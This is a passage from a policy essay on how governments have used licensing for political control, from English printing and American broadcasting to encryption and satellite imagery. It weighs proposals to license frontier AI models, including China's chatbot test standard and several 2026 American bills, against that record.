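The standard for the assessment is the Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service, which a national technical committee published in February 2024. A national standard that adopted most of its content took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: eight concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy, and two concern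 accuracy and reliability in services such as medical advice.

The company must build its own banks of test questions and draw samples from them at random:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000, from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
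| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The general question bank must have at least 50 questions on each risk in the socialist values and discrimination groups, and at least 20 on each other risk. A company also needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the socialist values group and 100 for each discrimination risk. These rules require more coverage of political content than of privacy or trade secrets, although the socialist values group also includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which many governments restrict.

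The limit on refusals prevents a company from playing safe with a model that declines to discuss anything political. The questions the model should answer must include some on China's political system, beliefs, history and national heroes, so the company has to train it to give acceptable answers on some of these subjects to pass the test. The limit helps users who want ordinary information, and it also gives the government a chatbot that can explain official positions.

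The agencies named political content in the text of the rules, so controlling it was not a drift from their original purpose. Their other aims, such as protecting privacy and preventing discrimination, are also real. The drafters narrowed the rules for economic reasons. An April 2023 draft would have held providers responsible for the truth of everything their models produced. After industry objected, the final version called for effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted companies and researchers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China.

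The rules also protected Chinese developers from foreign competition. Under the 2024 standard, a company building on another developer's model had to use one that the authorities had registered, and the lists published by the end of 2024 included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The government can also order blocks on foreign services that break the rules. American companies had their own reasons for staying out of China, so registration was only one barrier.

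Some effects of China's registration rules reach users abroad, because Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and it chose the questions. The comparison also does not show how much of the difference came from the registration rules and how much from training data drawn from a censored internet.

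## What the cases share, and which safeguards worked

In most of the cases below, officials used licenses for political control, surveillance or the protection of established companies, or critics accused them of doing so. Legislators and ministers had planned some of those uses from the start, so not all of them were gradual departures from a license's original purpose.

| Case | Stated purpose | Other use, proved or alleged | Drift? | How officials did it | How long it lasted | What ended it |
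|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English printing, 1662 | Prevent sedition and heresy | Protecting the Stationers' Company | No, planned | Licensers, a guild register, a cap on printers | 33 years, with a gap from 1679 to 1685 | The Commons let the Act expire |
| American radio programs, 1927 | Prevent interference | Closing stations over what owners said | Partly planned | Refusing renewal | Congress kept the power in 1934 | Nothing, though Congress narrowed it in 1996 |
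| New American services, 1945 | Prevent interference, protect local stations | Shielding established companies | Mostly a side effect | Delay, hearings, limits on rivals | About four decades | Court rulings, lotteries, auctions |
| Presidents and American stations, 1933 | Serve the public, air both sides | Pressure on critics | Yes | Hints, complaints, rival applications | On and off for 40 years | No single event; the Fairness Doctrine ended in 1987 |
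| ABC, 2026 | Enforce hiring rules | Punishing speech | Probably, a judge found | Early renewal order | Seven months | Preliminary injunction |
| German radio, 1926 | Keep radio out of party politics | Government, then Nazi, propaganda | Control was planned; the Nazis inherited it | Program conditions, state ownership | Until 1945 | Germany's defeat |
| RCTV, 2007 | Make room for public television | Removing a critic | Yes, a court found | Letting the license run out | Eight years to the ruling | Nothing; Venezuela ignored the ruling |
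| Klubrádió, 2021 | Enforce reporting rules | Removing a critic | Likely, not proved | Automatic bar on renewal | Five years to the ruling | EU ruling and a new government; bidding still to come |
| Encryption exports, 1976 | Keep foreign messages readable | Weaker encryption at home, police access | Yes, openly by 1996 | Key-length limits, key recovery | About 24 years | Lobbying, foreign rivals, lawsuits |
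| British call records, 1984 | National security | Records of much of the population | Unclear: same purpose, far wider use | Secret directions | 1998 to 2019 | Disclosure, a lawsuit, a new Act |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Keep hacking tools from foreigners | Leverage over later models, possible retaliation | Not proved | Export letter without reasons | 18 days | A fix, promises, withdrawal of the letter |
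| Chinese chatbots, 2023 | Public order, including political content | The same | No, planned | Tests and registration | Still in force | |

The best evidence of drift comes from encryption, where the Clinton administration published the new condition, and from cases in which officials revealed what they wanted in speeches, memoranda or tapes. The English and Chinese governments wrote political control into the rules themselves, so a safeguard that holds officials to the stated purpose would not prevent it.

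### How the power spread

Vague standards gave officials wide discretion. American commissioners could justify almost any judgment as a matter of "public interest," and British ministers could order whatever seemed "requisite or expedient" for national security. Governments could also close stations without proving a crime by refusing to renew their licenses, as they did with KGEF, WXUR and RCTV.

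Officials also attached conditions that had little to do with the licensed activity. Software companies promised to build key recovery into future products so they could export their current ones. Paramount and Nexstar dropped diversity programs while they needed the FCC's approval for their deals.

The bulk collection of British call records stayed secret for 17 years, and secrecy also left Anthropic without a stated reason to rebut. Unresolved proceedings cost companies money and made them cautious before any decision, as with the newspapers' FM applications in the 1940s and ABC's license renewals in 2026.

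A new government could also inherit all of its predecessor's controls. Papen's cabinet took the last private shares in German radio in November 1932, and Hitler became chancellor less than three months later. Members of the English Commons had worried about a similar risk in 1695, when they considered what a Catholic king might do with the licensing law.

### Courts

American judges upheld the decisions against Brinkley in 1931 and Shuler in 1932, and in 1969 they upheld the order to give Fred Cook airtime. They ruled against the encryption rules in 1999 and blocked the ABC review in 2026.

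In the three broadcasting cases the government won, the judges started from the shortage of frequencies. Source code was not scarce, so the judges in Daniel Bernstein's case asked whether officials had a deadline and whether a court could review a refusal. Judge AliKhan asked why the FCC had acted against ABC when it did.

AliKhan could answer because Trump and Carr had explained themselves in public. The justices who decided *Red Lion* did not know that the Democratic Party's monitors had alerted Cook and helped him complain. If Carr had kept quiet, AliKhan would have had only a suspicious date and Disney's record of answering the FCC's questions, a much weaker case.

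Some license holders won in court but gained little. Venezuela refused to obey the Inter-American Court, and Klubrádió won only after the extension it had been denied would have expired. In two other cases, the Commerce Department changed course before a court could issue a binding ruling. It rewrote the encryption rules before a larger panel could rehear Bernstein's case, and it withdrew the letter to Anthropic a week after a customer sued, probably for reasons unrelated to the suit. The people affected in both cases got most of what they wanted, but no court settled the limits of the department's power.

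In the United States, a license stays in force while the agency considers a renewal application filed on time. This rule may have protected ABC as much as the injunction did, because all eight stations kept broadcasting during the dispute. RCTV and Klubrádió had no such protection.

### Expiry dates and measurable rules

The expiry clause in the English press law worked because one house of Parliament could end the law by itself, though Parliament renewed or revived the law three times first. The FRC's one-year term did not help opponents of licensing, because letting it lapse would have given most of the power to the Secretary of Commerce. The British register of encryption providers expired on schedule, but opponents had already defeated the compulsory version.

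An end date on each order may matter more than an end date on the law behind it. Section 94 directions could run for years, while the British warrants that replaced them expire after six months. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic applied until further notice.

Officials have less room to favor a friend when the rule is a numerical limit, such as the one-watt limit in the bands that Wi-Fi uses. But Hungary's Media Council also applied a numerical rule, a threshold of two infringements, and the council itself decided what to record as an infringement.

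The 40-bit limit on exported encryption was easy to check, but no published analysis supported it. China's chatbot standard applies exact pass marks to political content. Measurable criteria make it harder to treat two applicants differently for the same conduct, but they do not ensure that what is measured is relevant to safety. The EU judges in Klubrádió's case addressed this gap by asking whether losing a station was a proportionate penalty for late forms.

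### Taking the choice away from officials

Comparative hearings were worth corrupting because officials had discretion over who won a license. Lotteries and auctions removed most of that discretion, though officials regained some influence when they reserved licenses for particular kinds of bidder.

Mark Jamison goes further in *The Government Shouldn't License Speech* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). He proposes auctioning broadcast frequencies like any others and letting the winners decide how to use them. Stations would have no content obligations and would be subject only to general laws, such as antitrust law. He accepts that the change would be disruptive, because today's radios and televisions depend on the existing bands, but argues that much of the audience has already moved to services that need no broadcast license.

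His plan would remove renewal decisions under the public interest standard, the kind of decision Carr used against ABC. But the FCC would still review license transfers when companies merge. AT&T and Verizon get frequencies at auction, yet they agreed to end their diversity programs to win approval for mergers. An auction plan would therefore also need a narrow test for transfers, limited to matters such as interference and competition.

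### Published material and disclosure

Since January 2000 anyone has been able to publish encryption source code without asking permission. The exemption has lasted more than 25 years because officials have nothing to approve.

Earlier exemptions left officials to decide which forms of publication counted. Philip Karn, for example, could export a printed book of source code but not a disk with the same text on it. Exemptions for publishing also didn't directly help companies that sold finished programs. Those companies got relief mainly by lobbying.

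Disclosure helped most in Britain. A commissioner's review, a tribunal ruling and a new Act followed the government's admission in 2015. But Parliament kept bulk collection, so disclosure changed how the agencies worked more than what they collected.

Disclosure often came too late for the people affected. The public learned what Nixon had said about the *Washington Post*'s television stations more than a year after rivals had applied for their licenses. Publicity can also help the person making a threat. Carr spoke about Kimmel on a podcast, and two large station owners acted within hours. They would have had less reason to be afraid if he had kept his views private.

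### Satellite images

American law on satellite photographs has a different kind of safeguard, a test of whether customers can get the same images elsewhere. Since 1992, private operators have needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, explains that the license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. Such an order goes to the satellite company instead of the newspaper that wants the picture, so it is hard to challenge as a prior restraint.

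The government has never formally used shutter control. In October 2001, when the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in fine detail. Congress had already passed a law that limits the detail in American companies' images of Israel based on what foreign companies sell. KeepTrack (2026) counts this law among the earlier restrictions.

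In 2020 the Commerce Department applied a similar idea to the whole industry. It now sorts satellites into three tiers:

1. If companies outside the American system already sell substantially the same images, the operator gets the lightest conditions and is not subject to shutter control.
2. If only other American license holders sell them, the operator must obey temporary orders to limit its images.
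3. If nobody else sells them, the operator can also face extra conditions for a limited time.

The eCFR, the online federal code, defines "substantially the same" to mean that one item is "a market substitute" for another. Any restriction must also cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary.

The first big test of the rule came after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first days, news organizations used commercial satellite images to show damage to American bases in the Gulf and that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian elementary school. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

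On March 6 Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf by four days. On March 11 it extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* quotes a Planet spokesperson as saying the change was "not the result of a directive or requirement from any government."

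That changed on April 4, when Planet told customers that the government had asked all imagery companies to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" of the region, according to CJR and Reuters (Shakil, 2026). Planet withheld images taken since about March 9 and released others case by case. Vantor, a competitor, also restricted access but said that it was following its own policies and had received no explicit request. Samson, a space expert interviewed in *It probably will start a precedent*, thought that no one had restricted images of so large a region before.

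SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in early July, nearly four months after the first holds, that Planet was restoring its images. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarizes a November opinion piece in *The New York Times*, describes access as only partly restored.

The reasoning behind the 2020 rule held up well. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the government's Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places. Iran also had its own satellite images and published some. A hold meant to keep information from Iran left American reporters relying on images released by Iranian state-affiliated media. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* located 128 of these images and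 checked 109 against pictures from a European public satellite program. The newspaper found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites.

But the rule limits only orders, and officials made a request, so they never had to show that no foreign company sold similar images, or that the area and the period were as small as possible. The American government is the companies' largest customer, and Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent last year. Government contracts may explain the companies' cooperation better than their licenses do.

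Critics suspect that the restrictions were really meant to hide embarrassing damage. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would have kept the images from being useful for targeting, and that he was not sure an indefinite hold added anything. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, another account of the *Times* piece, notes that the restrictions covered Gaza and southern Lebanon, where American forces were not officially stationed.

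Part of this has an innocent explanation. Planet had delayed images of Gaza in 2023, long before the war with Iran, and its first holds in March were its own decision. An Iranian drone had killed six Americans in Kuwait, so the danger to troops was also real, although CJR reported no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company. In May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran, which suggests officials took the threat seriously. The government agencies involved declined to explain the request, and no document about the motive has become public. The length and breadth of the hold make the critics' suspicion reasonable but do not prove it.

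A market test also depends on foreign sellers being free to sell. Kelevitch writes that by mid-July, European export controls had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after Washington made a formal diplomatic request. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies with government contracts. Such a plan could turn requests like April's into contract terms.

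### Independent commissions and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress gave radio licensing to a commission partly so that no single official would control it, with mixed results. Dean Burch, a former Republican Party chairman, led the FCC when Nixon's allies challenged the licenses of the *Washington Post*'s stations, but the commission renewed them. Earlier, though, the FRC had closed Shuler's station, and James Fly had discussed the newspaper inquiry with Roosevelt. Hungary's Media Council was formally independent, but the governing party had nominated all its members.

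In June 2026 the American version lost much of its legal basis. The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law that created the agency lets a president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump accused neither of them of any of these, and wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The ABA Journal described the firings as part of a broader campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

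Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision about an FTC commissioner whom Roosevelt had fired. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Congress could protect commissioners from being fired because their work was "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative," not part of the president's executive power.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices overruled that decision. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives the executive power to "a President." He reasoned that a president needs subordinates because one person cannot carry out all the laws, and must be able to dismiss them in order to answer to voters for what they do. The first Congress had accepted this in 1789, and the Court had confirmed it in 1926 in a case about a postmaster.

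Roberts then found that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues on the government's behalf. He also rejected the idea that independence frees an agency from politics, quoting an earlier opinion that independence often brings "increased subservience to congressional direction." Members of Congress constantly pressed the FRC in its early years, which supports his view.

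Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She pointed out that dozens of agencies have leaders whom a president may remove only for cause, and thought the Court should give weight to this long practice. Roberts answered that being common does not make a practice constitutional.

The ruling does not address what should happen to FCC commissioners, and Roberts wrote, "Nor do we determine the fate of officials not before us." He left open whether the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, might be different because of its history. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the Court in a companion case let a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove stay in office for the time being.

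The same reasoning very likely applies to the FCC, which also writes binding rules and decides cases, including license cases, and has no history like the Federal Reserve's. Its commissioners had less protection than Slaughter to begin with, because the Communications Act does not list grounds for removal, though lawyers had long assumed that the 1935 decision protected them anyway. Coats (2026), in *SCOTUS*, an article in the trade magazine *Radio Ink*, reads the Slaughter ruling as letting a president fire FCC commissioners without cause.

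The Supreme Court's decision changes little for a chairman who already agrees with the president, but it matters more for one who resists. AliKhan found that Carr had taken Trump's rhetoric as "marching orders," based partly on remarks from before the decision. Fly told Roosevelt that he had to avoid any appearance of punishing the press, and an official whom the president can dismiss at will takes a larger risk in saying so. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, was still in office and criticizing Carr in late November, but she now keeps her seat only as long as Trump chooses not to dismiss her.

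The law still limits how many FCC commissioners may belong to one party, but that limit does not require a president to fill the other party's seats. The FTC had no Democrats left after Trump's firings.

Defenders of the ruling say that the public will at least know whom to blame, and this has some force in licensing. If the president controls the FCC, it is harder for the government to argue that his demands to punish a network are unrelated to what the commission does. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that the ruling moves the agencies' large powers to the president without reducing them. He urged the Court to enforce other limits, including the rule against vague laws and the limits on how much lawmaking power Congress may hand over. The phrase "public interest, convenience, or necessity" would be an obvious one to test against those limits, though the Court has accepted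 it for broadcasters since the early years of the FCC.

### How common abuse is

Nearly all of these cases became famous because somebody alleged abuse. Routine renewals produce no lawsuits or leaked tapes, so historians seldom write about them. The cases can show how governments misuse licensing power, but not how often, and estimating the risk to an ordinary license by counting them would greatly exaggerate it.

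The FCC has seldom refused to renew a license because of a station's programs. WXUR was the only station to lose its license under the Fairness Doctrine in the doctrine's 38 years, and the commission also cited misrepresentations by its owners. Brookings' *The Trump FCC is leveraging public trust for political gain* (2026), an article critical of Carr, calls renewal "historically routine when basic obligations are met." Similarly, officials told the National Research Council in the 1990s that they approved nearly all applications to export encryption.

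A low refusal rate may mean that officials use the power sparingly, or that license holders give way before anyone has to refuse them. In the encryption case, companies discussed products with the NSA before applying and did not apply if they expected a refusal. No satellite company has ever received a formal shutter control order, but the public still lost access to months of images.

The threat of losing a license can influence station owners even when regulators refuse very few renewals, because owners act on their own guess about the risk. Hargis paid WGCB $7.50 for fifteen minutes, or $390 a year for a weekly program. Suppose the station's license was worth $100,000. If carrying the program raised the yearly chance of losing the license by more than about four in a thousand, the owner would on average lose money by airing it, even before paying a lawyer.

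In March 2026 Carr gave station owners more reason to fear losing their licenses. He told broadcasters whose reports on the Iran war he considered inaccurate to "correct course before their license renewals come up," and added that they "will lose their licenses if they do not" serve the public interest. Trump wrote that he was thrilled. Brookings argues that such remarks lead a broadcaster to ask which program will avoid trouble instead of which will serve the audience. Jamison, who wants to abolish the license altogether, agrees that power over licenses creates pressure even if officials rarely use it. Brookings and Jamison both oppose Carr, but their point does not depend on his motives. The station owners who dropped Kimmel's show in 2025 behaved much as they predict.

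Counting refusals or known cases can therefore understate the problem, because pressure that succeeds quietly leaves few records. A better measure is what license holders stop doing, compared with similar businesses that need no license. During the Watergate investigation the *Washington Post* kept publishing, while CBS, which owned licensed stations, dropped its instant analysis of presidential speeches for several months. The comparison is rough, because a newspaper and a network differ in other ways. Brookings notes that in early 2026 the late-night host Stephen Colbert accused CBS of not letting him air a scheduled interview with James Talarico, the Texas Senate candidate.

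Some licensing systems show little sign of use beyond their safety purpose. American radio amateurs have needed licenses since the Radio Act of 1912. Applicants who pass a written examination, which volunteers now administer, get a ten-year license. The FCC does not cap the number of amateurs or judge one against another, and they share the same frequencies. The rules forbid paid messages and secret codes. The government ordered amateurs off the air during both world wars but let them back afterward.

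Good design deserves some of the credit, particularly the fixed test and the lack of a quota, but low stakes probably matter as much. Amateurs cannot sell their licenses, reach small audiences and have no business to lose, so politicians gain little by threatening them.

Wi-Fi equipment is a more informative case, because billions of dollars of trade depend on it. Manufacturers need approval for each model, yet there is no obvious sign that governments have used approval for political ends. The officials who grant it check a device against technical limits and never learn who will use it or what that person will say.

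## Proposals to license AI, judged against this record

Many supporters of AI licensing want something closer to Wi-Fi equipment approval than to a radio license. Officials or auditors would test what a model can do, regardless of who made it or what its users plan to say. The proposals differ on who would run the tests and whether the government could stop a release.

### From a licensing agency to a power to block

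In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licenses. That July a white paper by academics, think tanks and industry experts introduced the term "frontier" for highly capable models that could threaten public safety, according to a later Lawfare article by some of its authors. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced general-purpose models. Congress passed neither Altman's plan nor the senators', and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

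According to Lawfare, a government could require a license to assemble the chips, train the model or deploy it. At the first two stages there is no finished model to test, so officials would have to judge the company or its plans. Blumenthal and Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 concentrated on deployment. The Energy Department would test advanced systems, and a developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

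In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares AI models to airplanes and asks for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Under his proposal, the government could block a model or reverse its release if outside testing showed unacceptable risk in hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, or automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asks for protection against political favoritism.

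Anthropic (2026) worked out the details in a framework it published with the essay. The framework covers companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would publish its own risk assessments and hire an outside evaluator, who could publicly disagree with them. If a company broke the rules, a government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

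Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) says that it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. The largest developers would have to hire outside auditors licensed by an under secretary of commerce. Licensing the auditors instead of the AI companies puts officials one step further from the companies, but an auditor worried about its own license might still be hard on a company that officials dislike. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes another bill, by Representative Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

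In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but by mid-September they had not published a text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company could challenge a block in federal court and that the senators were still arguing over who would run the tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would instead make the government go to court before it could stop a model. The model would then stay available while the judge decides, rather than being off the market during the company's challenge.

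Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would have to evaluate each advanced model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of the requirement therefore depends on CAISI's staffing. Still, a similar deadline at the FCC would have prevented the long delays that radio and cellular applicants faced there.

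*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) favors constraints on how companies develop and deploy models. Companies could report their compliance, and independent auditors could check it. Officials would then have fewer chances to rule on a single model, though a company could meet every constraint and still produce a dangerous one.

### Who would gain, and who could be punished

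David Sacks, the Trump adviser, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares licensing to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers could not enter the market. Anthropic has said it will put substantial money behind its proposals, which gives critics a reason to ask what it expects to gain.

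According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei answered that the rules he had supported exempted less capable models or companies that spent less than a certain amount on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because computing is expensive, but said this did not mean that only a few companies would survive.

The thresholds protect small startups well. Under Anthropic's figures, a company with $100 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would have no obligations, however dangerous its model. The thresholds help less once a company grows past them and has to compete with rivals that already have compliance departments. But none of these proposals limits the number of companies, and in the older cases officials protected incumbents most when they capped the number of companies or chose between applicants,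 so the more likely harm here is extra cost and delay.

A plan that Google and others support carries a higher risk of protecting incumbents. It would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokers fund and that regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawfare reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted an AI version operating by the end of 2026, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government office. But the big laboratories would fund the organization that writes rules for their future competitors, and the Stationers' Company used its power over printing to protect its members from competition.

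Opponents also expect officials to use any such power politically. The Center for American Progress shares this fear of retaliation but concludes that Congress should pass a law, because the president already has the power in practice. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, makes a related argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). He had predicted that the June order would lead to involuntary licensing, and saw the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. He also wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the safety concerns behind the government's actions were legitimate.

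Others would rather rely on companies' promises. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes a voluntary agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path to self-regulation, and lists questions it leaves open. But OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 was also voluntary, so the company had no order to appeal.

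After *Trump v. Slaughter*, making the licensing agency independent would add little protection, so protection would have to come mainly from the courts and the wording of the law.

### Models that anyone can download

Some companies let anyone download their models' weights and cannot recall the copies. Opponents of licensing say this makes it pointless to block an American model when a similar foreign one is available. In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open models.

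Anthropic did not sign their letter, and critics accused it of trying to protect its own closed models. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban. He told Fortune he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and deal with their particular risks.

Such rules may be hard to write. Anthropic's framework judges the risk of a model as the company deploys it, with its safeguards working. A company that keeps its weights private can block dangerous requests on its own computers, but people who download a model can often remove its safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass while an equally capable open one failed. This would be sensible if the danger were real, and no official would have to favor anybody, but it would also help companies like Anthropic.

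A 1979 case supports the argument that blocking dangerous information is pointless. A federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, as Mark and Scher recount. Still, a rule that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability can be worth having. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes releasing models in tiers, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get them first. A few weeks' head start would let them repair software before attackers could use the same model. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

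### Whether weights are speech

Requiring a license to release model weights is a prior restraint that needs special justification if the weights are speech, but Congress has much more freedom to regulate them if they are only a tool.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. Programmers use source code partly to explain ideas to each other, but people don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks. Mark and Scher likewise compare weights to object code, whose First Amendment status the *Bernstein* opinion left open. They think the training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected.

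Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, including an AI model, and that AI companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. If so, a law that blocked a model because of what it might say would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

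TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* says that most current regulatory proposals would fail this test. Its examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, which limit many ordinary conversations. A rule about help with biological weapons would be far narrower. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that governments already regulate many kinds of speech.

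Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could survive even strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), where the Supreme Court let the government bar an organization from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. They expect the danger of biological weapons to convince judges more than loss of control over an AI system, which may seem abstract.

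The same license could face different legal standards for different risks. A hacking test looks like a rule about conduct, because a model that breaks into a server is doing something, while a test of whether a model will explain how to make a toxin looks more like a rule about content, because the explanation is information.

Mark and Scher would build clear standards for approval and the *Freedman* safeguards (a prompt decision, court review and a burden of proof on the government) into any license. They note that a court might not require these safeguards if it found that the license was unrelated to the content of a model's output. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the First Amendment status of weights is unclear but that any license for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. This seems right, because the safeguards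 also make it harder for the government to punish a disfavored company.

### How far the older cases apply

Encryption controls are the closest precedent. Encryption programs and model weights are both software that people can copy easily, and foreign developers have offered alternatives to both. Both cases also involve secrecy: the government's test for deciding which models Trump's June order covers is classified, much like the evidence officials cited for the encryption controls in the 1990s.

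The comparison is also stronger because there are so few companies, roughly five frontier laboratories by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. Each will need officials' goodwill for its next model, so it has the same reason to keep quiet as the software companies that would criticize the export system only in confidence.

Radio is a weaker precedent for AI licensing because one laboratory's model does not interfere with another's, as radio signals can. Officials would have no reason to choose between two safe models, and the government could not use the scarcity argument that the Supreme Court accepted in *Red Lion*.

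An AI model could also do much more harm than a radio station. A badly run station could spoil reception or mislead listeners, but a model that helped someone create a deadly virus could contribute to a great many deaths before a prosecutor learned of it. This is the best reason to check models before release, but officials could easily misuse it, since few judges would want to be wrong about such a danger.

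Finally, testers can measure some of the dangers. They can give every model the same hacking tasks, and other testers can repeat them, whereas the FRC never had a way to measure the "public interest." But officials and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from Amazon's report on Fable because they disagreed about whether the flaw mattered. Repeating a test cannot settle that kind of dispute unless someone has set a pass mark in advance. The FAA can tell an aircraft maker which standards a plane must meet, but Anthropic writes that the discipline of evaluating frontier AI "is young."

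### One model and one hostile official

Suppose the head of a large AI company has criticized the president, and a Commerce Department official wants to keep the company's next model off the market. An outside evaluator has reviewed the company's existing models and found the risks acceptable. The official is careful never to mention the criticism.

| Step | Export letter, as in June 2026 | Anthropic's framework, with all its safeguards |
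|---|---|---|
| Finding a ground | Any national security concern | One of four listed violations |
| Getting agreement | No other department has to agree | A judge has to agree |
| Giving reasons | The letter can omit them | The agency has to prove the violation |
| During the dispute | The company withdraws the model | The company can release it, unless the agency wins an emergency block |
| Company's defense | Prove a hidden motive | Disprove the violation, or show that a rival got better treatment |

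With the letter, the official succeeds on the first day. The company could sue for retaliation, but it would have little evidence because the official kept quiet and gave no reasons. Meanwhile the company would be losing sales, and it might promise early access to later models to get this one back on sale.

Anthropic's framework limits the agency to a list of violations, so an official could not block a favorably evaluated model just by calling it dangerous. But the list includes hiring an evaluator who is not sufficiently qualified, and Anthropic would allow the agency to judge qualifications case by case. The official could declare the evaluator unqualified and ask for a ban on further releases until the company found another. Hungary's Media Council did something similar when it used late forms as grounds to remove Klubrádió.

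The rule on equal treatment would help here. If the agency had accepted the same evaluator's work for a rival, the company could prove it from the published reviews, without needing the official's emails. Since the agency would have to sue, the company could release its model while the judge compared the two cases. A published list of qualified evaluators would work even better, because the official could not dispute the qualifications of anyone on it.

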